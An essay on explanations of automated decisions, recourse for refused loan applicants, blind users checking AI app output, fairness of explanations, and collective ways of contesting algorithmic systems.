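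Ustun and colleagues used their method to compare models that were trained on public data on 30,000 credit card customers and were about equally accurate. Some models gave everyone recourse, while others left some people with none. They traced the lack of recourse to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults.

The researchers also trained two models on another dataset, one on everybody and one without people under 35. To get approval, the median young adult had to shift at least one input by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. Developers can therefore take away people's recourse without meaning to, and an audit before launch could catch this.

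### The route that the search leaves out

Getting the bank to correct both false records is a much better option for the applicant than earning more or waiting. The corrections would raise her score to 0.3 without her having to change anything about her life.

But a bank could easily set up its search so that this option never appears. In the credit card data, Ustun and colleagues marked a person's history of overdue payments as fixed. That makes sense if the record is accurate, since nobody can go back and pay on time, but a bank can quickly correct a false record. With payment history fixed, the search would cover only changes to income and years in the job. The bank would accurately tell the applicant how to make up for the two payments wrongly recorded as missed, but not that she could have the record corrected.

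In their other two datasets, they let late payments change. This would at least bring in the records, but the calculation is the same whether a person corrects a false record or waits for a true one to drop off the file.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to show people where to look for false records. They point out that people who don't know which data influenced a decision might have to check tens of thousands of items.

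Leaving out impossible changes can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. In their five examples, the counterfactuals for both Black students included being white. Students can't change their race, so a search for recourse would leave it out, but its effect on the prediction could be the strongest ground for a complaint. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to easy changes may lead people to believe that a decision depended on things under their control when it didn't.

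A bank could avoid both problems by sending the applicant two lists, one of changes she could make and one of facts that counted against her, which she would be asked to check. Banks that worry the second list would encourage people to dispute true records can ask for proof.

Ustun and colleagues worry that someone may use recourse to change the model's prediction without becoming more likely to repay, and then default on the loan. Correcting a false record doesn't carry this risk, because the applicant was always a better borrower than her file suggested.

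### Advice that fails in practice

Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with an income of 47,500. She finds a new job at that salary and applies again. Her time in the job has gone back to zero, so she scores 1.9 − 1.0 + 0 − 1 = −0.1 and the bank refuses her. Nobody had told her that changing jobs would count against her.

Barocas and colleagues use an example like this to show that people can't change one input without affecting others. Assuming that they can may also make her wait seem longer than it is. If she stays in her job and gets a raise of 2,000 each year, her time in the job increases along with her income, and she qualifies after four years instead of seven.

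| What happens | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her income rises to 47,500 in the same job | 0 | Loan |
| She takes a new job that pays 47,500 | −0.1 | Refusal |
| She stays seven more years without a raise | 0 | Loan |
| She stays four more years, with a raise of 2,000 each year | 0.02 | Loan |
| The bank corrects one false record | −0.2 | Refusal |
| The bank corrects both | 0.3 | Loan |

The bank could change its rule during those four years. If it raised the passing score from 0 to 0.1, it would refuse her with a score of 0.02. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the old model for people who had received advice from it, or agree by contract to give them the result if they met the terms within a set period. A bank might accept this for six months, but it would be much less likely to promise a loan four years ahead, since a recession could change who is able to repay.

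Other advice can help a person get a loan but leave them worse off overall. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance, and who would be foolish to stay in their current job just to protect a credit score. They also point out that lenders set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications. An applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may not realize that different changes could have qualified them for a cheaper one, and a lender could choose to mention only the loan that earns it the most.

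Some models also learn odd patterns. Ustun and colleagues list changes that would get a 28-year-old approved for credit, and one is to fall 60 to 89 days behind on a payment once, because their model had learned to give points for this. A search for the easiest change can pick up such patterns, so someone should check the advice before a bank sends it.

A bank could tailor the advice to the applicant, but to do this well it would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in invading her privacy to respect her choices. The bank could instead give her several options and let her pick. Companies may resist this because the options reveal how the model works. From the first and third rows of the table, the applicant could work out that the bank treats a year in a job as worth 2,500 of income. That disclosure seems minor for a bank, though a company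 with a more valuable model might object to revealing this much.

### Ranges instead of single targets

A bank could also give her a range. It might say that she would get the loan with an income of 50,000 to 55,000 and zero to two years in her job, even with the missed payments on file. The worst combination in this range is 50,000 and zero years, which scores exactly 0. She would then know that she could change jobs and how much she would need to earn.

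Few researchers have tested whether counterfactual explanations help people. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 7 percent of papers proposing ways to generate them include a user evaluation. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model. Some saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw a feature attribution, a single counterfactual or a range of them. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the AI's estimate by €50,000.

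| Explanation | Change in people's error, compared with no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Range | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

These changes are on a standardized scale, so ranges reduced people's error by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ranges were the only kind of explanation to do significantly better than no explanation, but the three kinds didn't differ significantly from one another, and the gap between −0.164 and −0.123 is small. These results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

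Later in the experiment, people chose whether to make an estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had seen ranges left it to the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations (log-odds coefficient 3.989, p < 0.01). The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying more on the AI probably helped in this case, because people tended to be further off when they made the estimate themselves.

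In another part of the experiment, people saw the facts about a house and had to predict the AI's estimate. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this. This is the most relevant result for recourse, because an applicant who plans to change her job has to make a similar prediction about the bank's score. Still, nobody in the experiment was trying to change a decision about themselves, and someone who needs a loan might study the explanation harder. A direct test would give people a fictional refusal and a few months of choices about jobs and debts, and count how many got approved.

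### Editing, correcting and asking

Recourse lets people change a model's output by changing facts about themselves, which doesn't help the worker with the chatbot's summary. The worker can edit the summary directly, just as a doctor can prescribe 50 mg when the system recommends 30 mg.

Mansi and colleagues list editing a response to suit one's purpose separately from correcting an error in the information behind it. The difference matters when other people rely on the same source. If a worker asks an AI system to summarize a report that contains a wrong figure, the worker can fix the figure in the summary, but a colleague who asks for a summary next week will still get the wrong one. Editing also does little to restore findings that the summary leaves out, unless the worker knows the report.

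Many of the participants' external actions involved another person. Doctors would call a pharmacist or the doctor on call, and teachers would talk to a colleague or a parent. Information about how to get help led to more external actions than any other category of information, but only if the help would come in time. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes. A teacher said they would lose faith in a system if they had to wait a semester for a correction, because by then the student would be in the wrong class.

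These statements describe an imaginary situation, and a busy doctor may not make the call. But they suggest that naming someone who can answer questions, and saying how long a reply usually takes, would be an easy way to improve many explanations.

### Working around a system

People also get what they need from a system in ways its designers didn't intend. When Chen and Gero required long prompts, one participant padded them with repeated letters. Similarly, if the bank judges income by the last three months of payslips, an applicant could take every available night shift for three months and then stop. This would raise the applicant's income in a way the bank didn't have in mind. Barocas and colleagues describe such gaming as a case of the gap between inputs and actions.

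Whether this is a problem depends on why the bank asked. The night shifts show that she can work hard for a while, but the bank wanted to know what she will earn over the life of the loan. But a workaround may be the only fair option for someone the rule doesn't fit well, such as a seasonal worker who earns a year's income in five months.

Staff work around systems too, and sometimes improve the results. Mansi and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) of an AI system that helps child welfare workers decide which cases to investigate. The study reported that the workers reduced racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions. They could not have done this if they had been required to follow its scores.

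A good workaround hides the fault it corrects for. Suppose one loan officer has learned not to trust the data feed, so she phones every applicant with unconfirmed missed payments. Her decisions are better than her colleagues', but the bank sees only that its system is producing good loans. When she leaves, the errors come back. If the software let her record why she didn't follow the score, the bank could find the pattern and fix the feed.

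### Refusing to use it

Two of the doctors said they got frustrated by wrong information or justifications and decided not to use the system. Another didn't mind if the developers had made a wrong assumption, as long as the system "still provides the right answer". Participants also used information about where the data came from to decide whether to use the system. One doctor wanted to know the sample size and whether the data came from a single institution or the whole country.

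Refusing to use a system can be sensible even when it is usually right. Suppose the worker could write a summary in 60 minutes. Checking the chatbot's version takes 15 minutes, and fixing it takes another 30 if it is wrong. The chatbot saves time whatever its error rate, since the worst case is 45 minutes. But if the summary has to be reliable enough for a court, and checking it means spending 50 minutes reading the whole report, the chatbot saves time only if it is wrong less than a third of the time. Current models are usually better than that, but even at an error rate of 2 percent, the worker saves only about nine minutes. A worker who would remember the report better after writing the summary might reasonably decline to use it.

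Workers can't always refuse to use an AI tool, because an employer may require it or set quotas that nobody could meet without it. Refusal also does little for other people unless somebody asks for the reason. A doctor who quietly stops using a dosage system because it ignores side effects protects their own patients, but not the patients of colleagues who still use it.

The applicant has even less room to refuse, because another bank may buy its records from the same company.

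## Who is able to respond, and who bears the work

The refused loan applicant has advantages that are easy to overlook. She can read the bank's letter, she kept her bank statements, and she has time to argue. Suppose another applicant has the same two false records and gets the same letter, but he is blind, and the bank has explained his score with a bar chart that has no text version. He has the same right to dispute the records, but he has to find somebody to read him the chart before he knows there is anything to dispute.

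Such differences matter for ordinary users too. Suppose two colleagues, one sighted and one blind, each ask a chatbot to describe a chart. The chatbot has a 2 percent chance of getting the main trend wrong, and passing on the mistake would mean a loss of 100, so the expected loss from not checking is 2. The sighted colleague can check by looking at the chart, which takes effort worth 1, so she does. Her blind colleague would have to interrupt a coworker or try a second app, which takes effort worth 5, so it makes sense for him to accept the risk. He is as careful as she is, but comparing the description with the chart is harder for him.

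### Checking a picture without seeing it

Many blind people use phone apps that read text aloud and describe what the camera sees, and have had to learn when not to trust the output. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 users of these apps about the errors they encounter and how they handle them. The researchers don't use the word "response-ability", though verifying and contesting an AI's output is most of what the term covers.

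The National Federation of the Blind helped recruit the participants, who lived in the United States. One had low vision and the other 25 were totally blind, about half of them with some perception of light. Before the interviews, which took place in September and October 2023, the researchers asked each person for three examples of an app's output: one they were confident in, one they were unsure about and one they had little confidence in. Everyone used Microsoft's Seeing AI, which recognizes text, colors and scenes. Seven also had early access to Be My AI, which uses GPT-4 to describe photos and answer follow-up questions.

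Some of the errors were hard to catch because they sounded reasonable. Seeing AI turned "10/01" on a work document into a deadline of October 1, when the date was January 10. It read a brownie recipe in fragments mixed with the nutrition information, and it left out the checkboxes and blank lines on forms. The apps also did worse with languages other than English and with products from outside American supermarkets. One participant couldn't use them to read anything in Korean. Another spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and the app then didn't recognize it.

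Participants had several ways of checking:

| Tactic | Example | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Try the app where the answer is already known | In a familiar bar, Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. | It shows how far to trust the app in general, not whether the next description is right. |
| Learn its usual mistakes | "Dot corn" in a web address means "dot com". | A plausible wrong date gives no such clue. |
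| Use touch or sound | An app suggested an ice pop, but the package felt like corn on the cob. | The person has to know the object already. |
| Ask a sighted person | A teacher asked colleagues whether the staff room really had a vending machine. It did. | Somebody suitable has to be there, and they may see private information. |
| Compare apps or devices | Two apps described the same thing as a clock and a hat. | Nothing shows which is right, or whether either is. |

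In the best check in the study, a participant tested Be My AI's answer directly, without a second opinion. The participant wanted to give family members a work phone number for emergencies, and Be My AI read out the extension. The participant called it to see whether the office phone would ring, but reached the school counselor instead.

Contesting the output was harder. The same participant typed a correction into the chat, got an apology, and liked having "the power to improve it". But the apology doesn't show that anyone changed the model. The AI described another participant's white cane in a photo as a "hiking pole", and kept that description after the participant asked whether it might be a white cane. The older apps offered no way to reply.

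Explainable AI researchers have often suggested displaying how confident a system is, but participants disagreed about whether this would help. One thought a low score would save time, because they would know to find a human reader. Another doubted that the score could mean much, since the app can't compare its reading with the original document. A third participant was too busy to care. More of them needed help with the input. They couldn't tell whether the photo was blurred or had cut off half the page, so they didn't know whether a mistake was the app's or their own. Seeing AI announces which edge of a page is visible, but the user still has to work out which way to move the phone and how far.

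Alharbi and colleagues interpret all this using disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's idea of *misfitting*. A wheelchair user fits a building that has an elevator and misfits one that has only stairs, although the person hasn't changed. This is close to Barad's point that the ability to respond depends on the arrangement a person is in. Misfits also get some credit under this idea, for becoming experts in getting around the barriers they keep running into.

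Interviews can't show how often these tactics catch an error, and people don't report errors they never noticed. The sample included only one person over 65, and the researchers, who are sighted, count that as a limitation. Since the study ended, Seeing AI, TapTapSee and Aira have all added language models. That probably makes it easier to ask follow-up questions, but one participant had already worried that people would trust a description more because it sounded human.

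### Explanations that assume sight

Most researchers who test AI explanations don't check whether blind people can use them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanation methods on end users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly color blindness, and only one included participants who reported any visual impairment. The most common methods were SHAP (33 studies) and LIME (30), and researchers usually present the results of both as charts.

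The calculation behind a chart needn't be presented visually. The applicant's attribution is three numbers, and it would take an afternoon to add text that works in a screen reader, such as "missed payments lowered your score by 1.0". A heatmap over an X-ray is much harder to put into words because the explanation is a location in a picture, and making it accessible is still a research problem.

Peixoto and colleagues also tried a way of designing for people with sight loss. With experts from the Canadian National Institute for the Blind, some of whom have sight loss themselves, they created a fictional user, Caroline, a 45-year-old traffic manager who has to judge an AI system's suggestions for traffic lights and speed limits. They then built a prototype for her and presented it to experts and, in a co-design session, to people who have lived with sight loss. Their preliminary finding is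 that people who can't see the screen understand simple explanations better than detailed ones, and that designers need to offer more than one format.

That finding deserves some caution. A long explanation is tiring to hear because a listener can't skim it the way a reader can. Letting listeners move around in the explanation could address this without shortening it. If the bank's short version for blind applicants omitted the list of payments, they would lose the only part that could expose the mistake.

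### An equal ability to understand and act

Computer scientists have mostly defined fair explanations by comparing the explanations themselves. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reduce many of the existing measures to one condition:

P(E | x, group a) = P(E | x, group b)

Here E is the explanation and x is the facts relevant to the decision. Among people with the same relevant facts, the distribution of explanations should be the same for every group. A bank would violate this if it told men that their debts had counted against them but told otherwise identical women that their income had.

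The bar chart passes this test because a blind applicant and a sighted applicant with the same file get the same chart, but only the sighted applicant can read it. Popoola and Sheppard therefore add *epistemic fairness*, which they define as the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them.

Factors other than sight can make this ability unequal. If two refused applicants both learn that they need to earn 17,500 more, one might be able to take extra shifts while the other cannot because she looks after a parent every evening. Wording may also matter, since "your income is too low" and "you would qualify with an income of 47,500" contain similar information but invite different reactions. People whom automated systems have treated badly may reasonably distrust even an accurate explanation, and making it clearer won't fix that.

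Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that no existing metric captures epistemic fairness. The audit they recommend ends with a study with people from the affected groups. It would measure whether participants can identify the main reason for a decision, whether they know how to contest it, and how fair they find the decision.

A study like that would be useful, but equality between groups is not enough. A bank could achieve it by sending everyone an explanation that nobody understands. The bank would also have to meet a minimum standard, such as nine in ten people in every group being able to find a false entry in a sample file. Researchers would also have to interpret rates of contesting carefully. If one group's files contain twice as many errors, its members should dispute them more often, so equal rates would be a bad sign.

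### Do marginalized people contest less?

Popoola and Sheppard state that users from marginalized groups are less likely to challenge algorithmic explanations because power dynamics discourage them. If true, this would be one of the most important facts about response-ability. They attribute the claim to a 2024 paper by Menon and colleagues on explainable AI in clinics, but their reference leads to *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* by Boone and Zhang (2024), which is about reinforcement learning, not people contesting decisions. The claim remains unsupported unless someone finds the study.

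People who expect an institution to ignore them may not bother to complain, but people who distrust it may be quicker to suspect a mistake. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing how often people with different levels of trust in the institution dispute the same error on file when they have the same chance of winning.

Who responds matters because institutions often use complaints to find their mistakes. Suppose a bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with 50 false records. In the first group, 40 percent of the people affected dispute the record, and in the second, 10 percent do. The bank upholds every valid dispute, so it corrects 20 records in the first group and 5 in the second. That leaves 30 people with false records in the first group and 45 in the second. A manager who looked only at the complaints would also conclude that errors were four times as common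 in the first group, and might send auditors to the wrong group.

### A fault in the system or in society

Someone who can read the explanation and wants to act on it still has to work out what kind of problem they are looking at. *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, offers a framework for this. It cites the 2023 paper on response-ability among the feminist work it builds on, but takes its own terms from two other sources.

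The mathematician Paola Lopez distinguishes three kinds of bias. Her example is an employment algorithm that Austria's job agency never put into use. The bank examples below are invented.

| Bias | In the Austrian algorithm | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical*: the data are wrong for reasons unrelated to inequality | It relied on pre-pandemic data to predict chances after the pandemic. | The data feed mixes up customers at random. |
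| *Socio-technical*: inequality makes the data wrong | It recorded only two genders, although Austrian law recognizes more. | The feed mixes up customers far more often when their names come from another alphabet. |
| *Societal*: the data accurately reflect an unjust world | Women, older people and non-EU citizens got lower scores because they had worse chances of finding work. | Migrants really do have fewer years in their current jobs. |

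The other source is the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice has two sides. *Recognition* means acknowledging people's identities and ending disrespect for them, while *redistribution* means changing who gets money and other resources. Fahimi and colleagues pair socio-technical bias with recognition, since the institution has to admit that it misrepresented a group and repair the system. They pair societal bias with redistribution, because changing the data won't remove inequality that the data accurately reflects. They leave out technical bias, which isn't a matter of justice in their sense.

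A person using the framework asks whether the explanation shows that the decision relied on an identity such as gender, or on something that stands in for it. If it did, they ask whether that use misrepresents reality. In one fictional case, a company's rejection letter lists a job applicant's attendance at an all-female college as one of the three main factors in the decision. The system was trained on old résumés, most of them men's, and learned to prefer men. The applicant can see the problem without special knowledge, and the letter may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, which the company would then have to disprove.

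In another example, a bank refuses a loan partly because the customer has no real estate loan. Discrimination has left women owning less property than men, so this factor partly stands in for gender. Hardly anyone would see that from the bank's letter, because they would need to know the history of property ownership. Even customers who knew it couldn't get the bank to correct anything, because the bank is right that they have no real estate loan.

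The framework is useful mainly because it keeps people from making the wrong demand. The refused applicant with the false records should ask for a correction. A migrant who has spent one year in her job would waste her time doing that, and should instead join others who want the bank to drop the factor. Fahimi and colleagues concede that the line between the categories can be hard to draw. One could say that the hiring system accurately mirrors a sexist industry, which would make its bias societal. It also seems hasty to say that societal bias can't be fixed inside a system. The bank can't make property ownership equal, but it can stop using it as a factor, and the researchers say that finding societal bias should open up the choice of not using a system at all.

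Both examples depend on unusually candid letters. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which inspired the hiring example, marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon sent no letters about this, and the public learned of it from Reuters in 2018, after the company had dropped the tool.

### Mapping the people behind an output

Users also find it hard to respond to people they don't know exist. In *Explaining the Ghosts*, a companion to their paper on response-ability, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude point out that AI systems depend on a great deal of human work, such as labeling data and maintaining software, and that companies often underpay for this work and keep it out of sight. They suggest that explanations should make users aware of this work, and propose a method from feminist research called *cartography*, which means mapping the whole system, from the model to the people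 and power relations that keep it running.

*Anatomy of an AI System*, by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler (2018), is probably the best-known map of this kind. It follows an Amazon Echo speaker from the mines that supply its metals, through the workers who label its training data, to the dump where it ends up.

A map of the bank's score would start from the −0.7 and extend to the team that set the weights, the company that runs the data feed, the clerk who matches payments to names, and the call center that takes complaints. For each, it could show who employs them, how much time they have and whom they can overrule. If the clerk has twenty seconds per record, the applicant would learn more about her missed payments from that fact than from any attribution.

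The map should also include users, whose work is just as easy to miss. A blind person who calls a phone extension to check whether an app read the number correctly is doing quality control that the app's maker doesn't pay for.

Cartography is still a proposal, and it isn't obvious what most users would do with a map of the global supply chain. Someone who wants a summary by noon won't study it. A union or a journalist would probably find it more useful. A careless map could also do harm if it named a clerk who gets twenty seconds per record and customers blamed her for the deadline.

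### Responding together

People can do much more about an AI system when they share what they find. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the algorithm that cropped large pictures for the timeline seemed to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test images, others repeated the tests, and the company investigated. Its researchers found that the algorithm did favor white faces, though the bias was much smaller than it appeared in the most striking posts. In 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most pictures automatically in its phone apps, then offered prizes to outsiders who could find more faults in the algorithm. The winner showed that it also favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

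No single user could have established this, because one bad crop might be chance. Alharbi and colleagues point out that users noticed the problem by looking at the pictures, which blind users couldn't do. The arrangement also did not last. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off most of the team that had run the investigation.

Several Uber drivers whom the company had accused of fraud and removed from the app went to court in Amsterdam with the help of a drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers get their data. In April 2023 the appeal court found that software had in effect made some of the decisions to remove them, with little more than symbolic human involvement. It ordered Uber to explain those decisions. That October, another court imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied.

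The drivers won, but they needed lawyers, an organization that understood data law, and years of patience. Few people could have managed that alone. Fahimi and colleagues make a similar point about resources and recommend setting up regular ways for people to pass their explanations to civil society organizations. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, already collects reports of algorithmic discrimination. With enough refusal letters from one bank, such a group could spot a faulty data feed, as could a counselor with many clients.

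Collecting letters means that somebody has to store them safely, because they contain people's incomes and debts. The people who send them in are not a random sample, so an advocate can use the letters to spot a pattern but not to estimate how common it is.

Users can also get involved before anything goes wrong. A review that Alharbi and colleagues cite found that 82 percent of studies of smart assistive devices for people with low vision hadn't involved blind people, and that researchers weren't working on the tasks blind people wanted help with, such as filling in paper forms. Alharbi and colleagues recommend *disability-centered audits*, in which disabled people find and document a system's errors. Their model is the project ACCESS SERVER, which pays disabled people to report barriers at cultural institutions, gives them templates to save effort, and passes on their reports anonymously.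 For AI apps, Alharbi and colleagues add that companies should tell contributors what changed as a result.

Paying participants solves part of the problem, but it gives them no control over the outcome. A company can hold a co-design session and still ship the product it had already planned. The simplest safeguard might be for the company to publish what participants asked for alongside what it did in response.

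### Does this leave users with the work?

A skeptic could say that response-ability is a flattering name for unpaid labor. The company releases a system that makes mistakes, and users are left to find them and take the blame for any they miss. An employer can tell a worker who passed on a wrong summary that the chatbot came with a warning, and a bank can tell an applicant that she could have checked her file at any time.

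There is plenty of evidence that responding to AI systems is work for users. One blind participant described the steps in reporting an error, from finding the feedback page to getting out a keyboard, and concluded, "pay me well". Another dreaded an app that would ask for feedback after every scan. The home owners whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed resented having to correct a city's AI for it. Some of the blind participants' complaints would not arise if the apps could read a table. One person said of biased errors, "I don't really care why [AI] got it wrong," and wanted the developers to fix them rather than explain them.

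Leaving users to find and report errors is also inefficient. Suppose 20,000 people each lose three minutes a week, or 1,000 hours in total, because an app scrambles tables. If an engineer could fix the problem in 200 hours, then within two days the fix would save users more time than it took.

Fahimi and colleagues warn that recourse can turn a shared problem into an individual responsibility, and that the burden may fall unequally by gender. For example, a woman who left work to raise children might be told that she needs seven more years in her job. The advice is accurate, but it leaves the rule unchanged and all the work to her.

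Defenders of response-ability can answer that the concept has always applied to more than users. Klumbytė and colleagues also ask designers whom they are accountable to and how they can give those people more ways to respond. On that reading, a bank that publishes an appeal form and then blames applicants for not using it has failed at response-ability.

This reply explains the concept fairly, but the concept can't compel anyone to act, and the cases only partly support the reply. Twitter took over the work its users had started after a public embarrassment, but later cut the team that did it. Uber explained itself only under a court order, and then only partly. The maker of Be My AI invited users to report their experiences, but Alharbi and colleagues found it unclear where or how to do so. None of these companies was trying to follow the 2023 paper, so their conduct can't show what designers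 who took it seriously would do. But it does suggest that most institutions will accept their half of the work only if a law, a union or bad publicity forces them to.

You can tell whether an institution has accepted it by what happens after someone reports an error. If the bank only changes the applicant's 2 to a 0, the next customer with a similar name will have to find and dispute the same mistake. If it traces the error to the data feed and searches for other files with the same fault, her effort saves other people from having to do the same work, including the blind applicant who never got anyone to read him the chart.
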